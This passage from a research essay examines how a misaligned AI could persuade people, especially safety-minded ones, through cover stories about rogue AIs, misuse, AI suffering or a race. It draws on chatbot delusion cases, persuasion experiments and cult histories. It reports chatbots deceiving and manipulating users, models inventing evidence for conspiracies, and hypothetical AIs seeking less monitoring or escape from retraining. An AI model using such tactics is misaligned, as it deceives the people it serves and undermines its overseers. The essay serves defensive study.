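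Because delusional messages often came close together, these effects accumulated. The largest was the chatbot's influence on itself, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The user typically caused the sudden jumps, and the chatbot kept the delusions going. A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions. Deliberately feeding people's delusions would be unethical, so the researchers could not run an experiment, and some unmeasured cause may explain part of the pattern.

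The requests are also poor evidence that the chatbots had an aim. James could not have freed ChatGPT by following its instructions, because the model stayed on OpenAI's computers and he had no copy of it. Brooks's emails to security agencies did nothing for the chatbot. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes Micky Small, a writer who went to a beach at sunset to meet a soulmate who did not exist. It is hard to think of a goal that all these requests would serve, but each continued a story the user cared about.

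The false promise to alert OpenAI is harder to classify. A system that wanted to stop Brooks from complaining would have made that promise, but so would one that tends to tell upset users what they want to hear. ChatGPT's confession to Torres doesn't settle the matter, because a model playing a villain who repents would produce the same words. None of these studies varied what the model stood to gain, so they can't rule out that it had an aim, but they give little reason to assume it did.

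### Defending against a story that nobody planned

If a chatbot can tell a recruiting story without any aim, looking for bad intentions will miss many harmful cases. A monitor reading the chatbot's reasoning might find only an effort to be supportive. Asking the chatbot about its motives is no better, and Brooks's repeated reality checks failed for much the same reason. He made progress when he took the claim to a system that had not spent three weeks building the story with him.

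Developers can make such stories rarer without first deciding what causes them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real spirals to newer models and measured how often their replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. The rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, but about 70% for one version of Grok. Every model tested showed some of the harmful behaviours the researchers looked for, and giving GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation made its answers worse.

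That fits an explanation from Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd (Longreads, 2025). Starting a new conversation may therefore help, unless the user pastes in a file that recreates the old persona. A good test result may also go out of date quickly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of a chatbot service twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

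Unplanned stories also make a planned one harder to spot. A safety team that has seen hundreds of chatbots beg for rescue will reasonably treat the next plea as role-play, and will usually be right. A misaligned AI could exploit that habit. It could also exploit attachments that users had already formed, as they had with GPT-4o, without telling them a story first. The team would do better to look at what the AI asks people to do, such as move files, widen permissions or keep something from a colleague.

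## How well can AI systems persuade people to act?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how people's stated opinions change after one conversation, not whether people act. Changing stated opinions is easier, and AI systems do it well, often better than skilled people. They can also get people to sign petitions, give away small sums and reveal personal details. None of the main experiments has tested whether AI systems can persuade someone to make a secret, irreversible sacrifice.

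### How far does one conversation move people?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again.

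Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in live text chats with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.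 None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What makes an AI persuasive?

The debaters were at a disadvantage mainly because they wrote more slowly. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then let the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, and limited the AI to roughly a debater's pace and message length. The AI's lead disappeared with both changes, but not with coaching alone.

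The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is too short for anyone to check 37 claims. Across the experiments, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

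Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that the models persuaded people mainly with facts, or things that looked like facts. Telling a model to use plenty of information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. But telling models to use plenty of information also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

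The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points, less than half the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. They also built a model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. With this help, a small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wanted a persuasive AI would not need the most advanced one.

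Evidence on personal tailoring is mixed. A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that AI-written messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. In much larger experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tailoring added less than half a point on average. The models in those experiments were given the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. An assistant that had handled someone's email for a year would have far more information, so these results may understate how much tailoring could help it persuade them.

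To persuade someone, an AI may not need to work out what they are thinking. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), using a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals and chooses which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

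With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically clear only when it could see information about the target. People apparently respond to rhetoric that had no effect on the programmed target. This suggests that an AI could tell an effective cover story without understanding its target as well as a good fraudster would. Newer models may be better than o3 at asking the right questions.

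### Can an AI persuade people of something false?

Most political opinions are neither true nor false, but a cover story is false by definition. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, nearly always a false one, and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

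The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

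The truth did have some advantages. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its boost to belief in conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, but it reduced belief about as much as before. In the first experiment, 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy, while 16% moved that far away from it. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

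The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements that the model selected and arranged to mislead, which Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion. A person who checked each statement separately would have found little wrong.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. Arguing for a conspiracy changed their private beliefs much more than it changed what they were willing to post. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. If so, a request for secrecy could be especially useful to a deceptive AI, because someone who acts in secret does not have to worry about looking foolish.

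### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

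The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach that worked best on opinions was the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Asking for a small commitment first, a version of the foot-in-the-door technique that cults also use, raised it by 20.6 points. Combining all the other strategies worked best, raising it by 23.7 points.

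Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI that warned safety-minded people of a danger they already believed in would likewise only have to convince them that it was time to act.

AI can also persuade people to donate money, at least in small amounts. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professionals from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the professionals raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

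Larger sums may be harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity if they won it. Participants found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than a human adviser's and rated it more trustworthy. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could easily be due to chance. So people can find an AI convincing without doing anything differently. However, ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade anyone, and any amounts it suggested were about the same as those human advisers suggested, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would fail if it tried.

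Akbulut and colleagues found that how well AI persuades people also depends on the kind of decision. They compared 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided information cards. The chats made people more likely to invest a small bonus in a fund and more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on whether they would give part of a bonus to a campaign group or spend it on a health supplement. The campaign groups did not exist, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, which was sensible for the experiment but removed the simplest independent check.

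Some smaller studies test requests closer to those a misaligned AI might make. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, participants messaged both a human and an AI posing as human. Each partner later asked them to download an app, and 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did. The study had only about 22 participants, so a handful of people account for the difference.

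*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to draw out private details. In the two most successful versions, 79 of 83 people disclosed something. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes an AISI study in which 16,000 people played games of deception. The players had an incentive to keep information from an AI partner, but AI systems were still better than humans at getting it out of them.

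These acts require little sacrifice, and people in a paid study may reasonably expect the researchers to protect them from harm. An engineer who decides to give an AI a password could lose their job or cause a disaster. Researchers would struggle to test that decision realistically without deceiving people at work. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) outlines experiments on the people who develop and oversee AI, and reports that experts disagree about how well such persuasion would work.

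### Would an AI try?

An AI that can persuade people will not necessarily try to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model is willing to try. The eval instructs a model to persuade a simulated user on one of 600 topics, and another model judges whether it made an attempt. One category of topics, "undermining control", includes persuading the user to grant the AI full access to a computer system.

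Many of the models available in August 2025 tried to persuade users even on clearly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the topic, but almost never refused after researchers trained it to ignore its safeguards. After the researchers told Google about their results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was much less likely to try.

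Costello and colleagues used the same method to judge four newer models in their conspiracy experiments. They told each model to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
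| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 could clearly change minds, because belief fell when it ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. It stood out because it refused to mislead people. Developers have since released newer models, and each needs its own test, since GPT-5.2's refusal is weak evidence of how they will behave.

These tests measure whether a model obeys someone who wants to mislead others. For the risk from a misaligned AI, it matters more whether a model manipulates people without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to support a policy, while telling it not to deceive them. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative element, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When they told the model to use such tactics, 30.3% did. Google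 also published results from this work in Gemini 3's model card, which describes the model's tests and limits.

The 8.8% figure doesn't show what a model would do with a goal of its own, because the researchers supplied the goal. The AISI incident is better evidence that an agent may deceive people without being told to, although that agent was also pursuing an assigned task.

More manipulation did not reliably lead to more success. In the policy conversations, people were about as likely to change their minds whether or not the model was instructed to manipulate them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with larger ones. If the tactics caused these differences, naming an enemy might make a cover story more convincing than describing a frightening threat would.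 But the model may have used fear more often on people who were already resisting.

### Could powerful AIs be extremely persuasive?

The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that these experiments test the wrong situation. It considers AIs that are better than people at every remote job, and assumes that they are trying to deceive their users. Such an AI would be more like an adviser who has been right many times before than like a salesperson.

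In the essay's main example, an AI tries to convince a politician that a long-serving adviser is secretly working against them. The politician ignored the AI once before, and the resulting emergency repairs cost $40 million. A think-tank report and messages from voters seem to support the accusation, but the AI has fabricated or amplified much of this evidence. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI gives only weak ones. Politicians who refused to rely on such an AI might make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they would work more slowly than their rivals.

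The essay expects people to accept "slightly crazy" things from an AI, without claiming that an AI could convince them of anything, and doubts that an AI would need more than that. This seems plausible if one AI controls most of what a person sees. The essay's historical support is weaker. It cites tobacco executives who kept saying that smoking was safe, but they had a financial reason to say so, whereas a politician has a strong reason to find out whether a loyal adviser is being framed.

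The best evidence on the sceptical side is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion in another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

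The main problem was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40% of users never saw it mentioned. An AI that helps a security team would not have this problem, because its users ask it about threats every day. The chatbot also had no control over the news or what users' colleagues told them, so the experiment doesn't test the essay's scenario. It does suggest that an AI trying to influence people unnoticed may have to wait a long time for a chance.

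Sceptics also expect people to become more wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before a persuasive chat gave people some protection, and *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines using a second model to oversee the conversation. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, people were easier to persuade if they trusted AI more and harder to persuade if they used it often. Safety-minded people may therefore be harder to persuade than most, since many of them use AI often and distrust it, but these studies did not test them as a group.

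Firm opinions protect people from persuasion less than one might hope. People who disagreed with the AI at the start often changed their views more than average, partly because they started further from its position. But they were usually discussing policies that would not affect them that day, and they might have argued harder if their own job or a friend's had been at stake.

These effects fade, which is reassuring about elections but much less so about passwords. An engineer who hands over a password and regrets it a month later cannot undo what the AI has done with it. The sceptics' case is stronger when the target has time and a source of evidence that the AI does not control. In the essay's example, the politician could start by asking the adviser about the accusation in person.

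## Which cover stories could work on people who worry about AI?

The petition experiments suggest that a deceptive AI could more easily use people's existing beliefs than change them. Many safety-minded people believe that some AI systems will be dangerous, that companies or governments may misuse them, that AI models might be able to suffer, or that a careless developer could overtake a careful one. Each of these beliefs is reasonable and could support a cover story.

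| Story | Value it appeals to | Help the AI would seek | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI: another AI is the real danger | Protecting humanity | More access or less monitoring, so that it can fight the other system | The other system is dangerous, this one is safe, and the extra access would stop the threat |
| Misuse: the developer or a government will abuse this AI | Preventing abuse of power | Secrecy, leaked documents or a copy of the model outside the company | The plan exists, nobody with legitimate authority can stop it, and the AI would do less harm in other hands |
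| Rescue: this AI is a victim | Compassion | An end to inspection, retraining or shutdown, and people to campaign for it | The AI can suffer, its treatment harms it, and the help would relieve that harm without creating a worse danger |
| Race: a rival is about to win | Responsibility for the future | Shorter tests, an earlier release or more computing power | The rival is close, relaxing the checks would change who wins, and an unchecked winner would be safer than the rival |

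The ChatGPT users Eugene Torres and James acted on versions of the misuse and rescue stories, though neither worked on AI safety. The rogue-AI and race stories are extrapolated from how fraudsters and cults work.

### Another AI is the real danger

An AI telling the rogue-AI story would act like the fake bank employee in a phantom-hacker fraud, who confirms that there is an intruder and offers to deal with it. Much of this would sound like ordinary work at an AI company. Levy and colleagues expect AI systems to help people decide how to control AI, such as what permissions to give an agent or whether to use a particular monitor. An engineer who relies on one model to watch others may see nothing odd when it reports a problem and asks for more access.

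The story's weak point is that evidence against one system is not evidence for another. Both could be misaligned, or one system could be playing both parts, as phantom-hacker gangs do. Someone who has worked happily with an AI for months may miss this because they already feel sure it is on their side.

In a 2009 talk, Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, used the term "anthropomorphic trust" for our tendency to trust someone who has repeatedly been kind and reliable, and to want to defend them when others accuse them. He argued that this reaction bypasses intellectual analysis, and that a friendly, human-like AI would trigger it too.

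Sotala later noticed the reaction in himself. He saw Anthropic's Claude as a friend, and in thinking about AI risk he had partly been trying to protect it from suspicion. Then someone pointed out that if alignment is hard, unaligned AIs would destroy the present Claude along with everyone else. A friend of Claude should therefore want to know whether alignment is hard. Sotala began to picture himself, humanity and Claude on one side and a horde of unaligned AIs on the other, and found it easier to take the arguments for danger seriously.

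A deceptive AI telling the rogue-AI story would want its target to hold much the same view as Sotala. But Sotala concludes from that view that people should examine the evidence more closely, including evidence about Claude's successors, whereas a cover story works only if people stop examining it.

Sotala's account is one person's introspection, so it can't show how common the reaction is among safety-minded people. But it fits Lofland and Stark's finding that attachment tends to come before belief. It also shows that someone can describe the effect accurately and still succumb to it years later.

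### The developer or a government will misuse this AI

Some bank fraudsters tell their victims that the bank's staff are involved in the crime. Similarly, in the misuse story, the AI says that the managers and security staff who could check its claim are planning the abuse. This would give its target a reason to ignore everyone who might object.

Many safety-minded people already distrust AI companies. In Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor describes a similar attitude among rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. She says some of them believe that society behaves very badly, for example by developing self-improving AI, and that mainstream experts are unreliable, so they should work things out for themselves. When some find they can't do better alone, they look for someone who can.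 "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," Taylor says. An AI that had often been right could become one of the alternative authorities they turn to.

Distrust of the company should also count against the story. The target has to believe that the developer is too reckless or corrupt to be in charge of the AI, but also that it built an AI honest enough to be believed on this point. Someone who thinks no company knows how to align its models has good reason to doubt a model that accuses its maker.

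The accusation could still be true. Companies and governments do abuse technology, and employees who expose them can do a lot of good. But proof of the abuse would not show that the AI's remedy was sound. If a company did plan to use its model for illegal surveillance, a copy running secretly elsewhere would be beyond the reach of the company and of any court or regulator. An employee could report the plan without giving the AI anything.

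### This AI is a victim that needs rescue

In the Spanish Prisoner, a fraud that goes back at least to the nineteenth century, a stranger writes that a wealthy person is in prison abroad under a false name. The stranger asks the victim to pay for the prisoner's release and tell nobody. After each payment, the stranger reports a new difficulty and asks for more money. An AI telling the rescue story would present itself as the prisoner, and the helper's reward would be knowing they had done right.

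Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, defended an AI in this way in 2022. He had begun testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language the previous autumn, and he came to believe it was sentient. LaMDA told him it was afraid of being turned off and wanted everyone to know it was a person. His questions had encouraged such answers, since he first told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient.

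Lemoine presented his case to executives in April, and they rejected it. He later said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to LaMDA. In June Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality, and he made his claims public. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues, asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. Google dismissed him in July.

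LaMDA was much weaker than today's models, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a plan. Lemoine knew how such systems worked, and testing this one was his job, so technical knowledge and a tester's role don't fully protect someone. But Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

How to treat AI models is now a practical question for developers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed the model about its situation and published some of its requests in the system card, the company's report on the model's tests. *Sympathy for the Model or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it would be very unsafe to grant nearly all of those requests.

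The essay imagines a more intelligent and more persuasive successor that asks for a permanent memory, which it will mostly write itself. It then asks Anthropic to stop changing its values so much and to stop inspecting its internal workings, since it is happy to interpret itself. Finally, it asks for more control over the training of the next model. Each request weakens a way the company might notice or correct a problem, though none sounds outrageous, and the new memory even makes the model slightly better at programming.

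A model that sincerely wanted privacy but had slightly wrong values could do as much harm as one that was lying about its feelings, so the argument applies to both. A company with no compassion would not be open to this particular risk, so the essay argues that people who care about AI welfare need to think about where their kindness could lead, not that they should stop caring.

Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first AI welfare researcher, doesn't think AI welfare and safety are fundamentally in conflict. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in August 2025, he said that many measures could be good for both, and that serious conflicts arise mostly in extreme scenarios. He put the chance that models available at the time had some form of conscious experience at roughly 20%, and if he is even close to right, it would be careless to ignore that possibility.

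Fish accepts that, on some theories of welfare, safety work could harm models by monitoring them, deceiving them in tests and shutting them down, though he thinks it is unlikely to be harming them at present. He also gives the example of a model that claims to be sentient and therefore asks for an enormous budget and unmonitored computers with internet access. "I don't think we should give that to them," he says.

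That request is easy to refuse because it is so large. The sequence in the essay is harder to refuse, because someone who has granted three modest requests may feel mean refusing a fourth. Granting a small request makes people more likely to grant later ones. This effect is weaker than psychologists once thought, but it seems stronger for good causes. A developer could protect itself by judging each request together with those it has already granted, and by preferring measures it can reverse.

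Some measures reduce oversight only a little. The essay describes a company keeping a retired model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, as basically harmless. It also presents little objection to letting models refuse some conversations, although it warns that a model could use this to avoid work on training its successors.

Several readers replied that concern for AI welfare is justified even if models are dangerous. One suggested that people keep control of AI now and make up for any harm once it is safe to do so, as a government might compensate someone it wrongly locked up as a suspected terrorist. Another argued that if AI systems ever gain power, they will be even less likely to show concern for people who showed them none. A third wanted developers to promise now to honour the harmless preferences of today's models later. Someone who hears the rescue story could use these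 replies to take an AI's suffering seriously without setting it free.

Another reader claimed that a perfectly aligned AI would care only about people and would decline any moral status. If so, a plea for rights would be a sign of misalignment. Others objected that an AI that shared human values might well care about its own welfare, as many humans do. This disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and until it does, a request for better treatment does not show whether an AI is dangerous.

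A model's statements about its own welfare also don't show much about how it feels. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, Mowshowitz thinks that a later Claude model answered questions about its welfare as though it had been trained on how to answer them. He takes AI welfare seriously, probably a little more than Anthropic does. His criticism applies equally to a model that says it is content and one that says it is suffering.

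People can also become an AI's defenders without hearing a rescue story. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes how Claude Opus 3 had gained a following by the time it neared retirement. According to Anthropic, users were drawn to its playful, sensitive character and the care it expressed for the world. One person who replied to Sotala had become an advocate of AI welfare by talking to a Claude that always agreed with them. They found this odd, since their views had moved in exactly the direction a power-seeking AI would want. They also worried that they might work hard to rescue their friend Claude from a malicious system, only to find that the friend they imagined had never existed.

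### A rival is about to win

The race story works like a safe-account fraud, in which the victim feels there is no time to call the real bank before a thief takes the money. The AI claims there is no time for safety tests because another company or country will get ahead. This could work on people who joined an AI company because they thought careful developers should lead the field. It is less likely to work on people who want everyone to stop developing AI, since the AI would be asking them to speed up the work they fear.

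*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a speculative essay, considers an AI that can influence people but can't yet seize physical power without a serious risk of being shut down. It argues that such an AI would first build human support, telling different people different things. If governments limited the computing power developers could use for training, the AI would try to talk people out of the limit. It might also adopt its developers' favourite philosophy for a while. The people best placed to switch it off might have a financial reason to leave it running.

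The race story is hard to recognise as a cover story inside a company, because an AI arguing for an earlier release would be recommending what the sales department wanted anyway. Bank fraud is easier to spot because the fraudster asks for something the victim would never normally do.

Experts can also stay in a race after the reason for it has gone. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Many of them had not seen the evidence, and the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue. Still, nobody had deceived them about Germany, and their original fear was reasonable. An AI that wanted to exploit such a fear could exaggerate how close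 a real race was.

Companies and governments keep their most advanced work secret, so a claim about a rival's progress is hard to confirm. Even if the rival were close, skipping the tests might still be a mistake, because it could leave the world with two untested systems instead of one.

### High stakes and a readiness to act

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with small groups in or around the rationalist community. Several of these groups had gone badly wrong. Brennan thinks the beliefs themselves caused much of the harm in these groups, whereas many academics treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for its leader's control.

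Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire "agency", or pursuing your goals even when that means doing something unusual or breaking rules. Brennan wants them to keep both habits, and credits rationalists with being right about Covid-19 when many others were wrong and with being among the first to warn about AI. But the same habits make a false belief more dangerous, because people who have them are more likely to act on an alarming story they find convincing.

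Many rationalists expect AI that matches human abilities to arrive very soon and to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. But many people who want to help don't have the skills for technical AI safety research or policy work. According to Brennan, some therefore attach themselves to any project that seems like it might help, and the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. An AI that offered such a person a secret part in saving the world would be giving them the kind of role they were already looking for.

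The most violent of these groups is the Zizians, a loose circle of vegan anarchists. Outsiders named them after the blogger Ziz LaSota, whom many describe as their leader, though members reject the name and deny having a clear leader. Six deaths have been linked to the group, according to *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026).

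Curtis Lind rented land in California to members of the Zizians and sued them for unpaid rent. In November 2022 several people allegedly stabbed him, and he shot two of them, killing one. In January 2025 someone killed Lind before he could testify. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent and an associate of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. A year later, seven people were fighting criminal charges in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

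In June 2026 prosecutors charged a member of the Zizians over the killing of her parents in 2022, and they don't think she acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). LaSota faces a federal gun case in Maryland and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). The trial over the first attack on Lind is due to start in January 2027.

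Brennan traces the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make choices. The Zizians had argued over several years for this version, in which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Isolation and a strange sleep practice probably made its flaws harder for them to see. But the man charged with murdering Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest, apart from reading her blog.

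If that is right, written arguments alone may be enough to make a person adopt such beliefs, and a contained AI can supply them. But the case is weak evidence that arguments alone would be enough. Brennan calls any account of the group's inner life speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. Readers also reacted very differently to LaSota's blog. One was horrified at first but kept reading because a trusted member of the community had recommended it. Another thought most of it was obvious nonsense.

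Other groups did less harm but show more clearly how people lose touch with outside opinion. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a follower objected to something its leader had done, the leader would ask several other followers what they thought. If three said the leader was wrong and a fourth said he was right, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. The objector heard a sincere opinion from someone who seemed independent, but never learned about the other three. An AI that can consult many sources, or many copies of itself, could similarly choose which answers to pass on.

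At Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, teams kept their work secret even from one another. Researchers lived together and got their food, friends and therapy through the organisation. Some teams stayed fairly normal, but others came to believe in demons. The secrecy prevented the saner teams from noticing this and speaking up.

Brennan found that groups were healthier when they did something that could visibly fail, such as writing a computer program or building a dome in the desert, and less healthy when they spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's motives. All four cover stories could end in the conclusion that hurting people is acceptable or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. Brennan advises readers to trust long, abstract chains of reasoning less, especially when they end in such conclusions.

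None of these groups formed because of an AI's story, and ten interviews can't show that rationalists are unusually easy to recruit. Brennan describes most of the community as remarkably functional. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and only get more attention because a murder with an unusual philosophical justification makes a better story. In addition, many safety-minded people aren't rationalists.

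### Reasons to expect resistance

Safety-minded people have an advantage because they know an AI might lie to them. People who knew more about scams were more likely to resist the invented government agency. Someone who has read about the AI-box games should find an AI that asks for secrecy and more access about as suspicious as a caller who mentions a safe account. Many safety-minded people can also read code and logs, so they can test some of an AI's claims directly, as Demir did.

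However, expertise helps only with claims the expert can check. A machine learning specialist may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a foreign laboratory is about to win a race or whether a manager is planning a crime. According to recent work cited by Levy and colleagues, people seem to be quite bad at noticing research sabotage even in their own field, and even when a language model helps them.

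Levy and colleagues also say that AI safety researchers have paid less attention to persuasion than to technical sabotage, such as hidden flaws in code. When these researchers plan how to get useful work out of an untrusted AI, they often assume that the human overseer is reliable, though short of time, and don't consider that the AI might try to win that person over.

We therefore don't know whether knowing about deceptive AI protects people from it. The large persuasion experiments recruited members of the public. Levy and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied the threat to human control systematically, and the eight experts they surveyed disagreed widely about how well such persuasion would work.

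The same knowledge could even make the rogue-AI story more convincing, because someone who expects AI systems to deceive people will easily believe that another system is doing so.

Colleagues may protect people against a cover story better than expertise does. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that an AI would probably gain little by working on a small circle of people at its developer, since they would probably split into factions unless they all gave in at about the same time. An AI that approached ten engineers might need only one of them to help, but any of the other nine could report it. This protection is weakest when an engineer is ready to act alone, because the others may not find out until it is too late.

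## Which checks stopped false claims of authority and fraud?

In two experiments, researchers phoned hospital nurses in a doctor's name and ordered an overdose. Nearly all the nurses in the first experiment went to give the drug, but only two of the 18 in the second were prepared to. The nurses in the second experiment knew the drug and could ask a colleague. Knowing the subject and being able to consult someone also seem to help people outside hospitals resist false claims of authority, though it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

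### Nurses and the overdose orders

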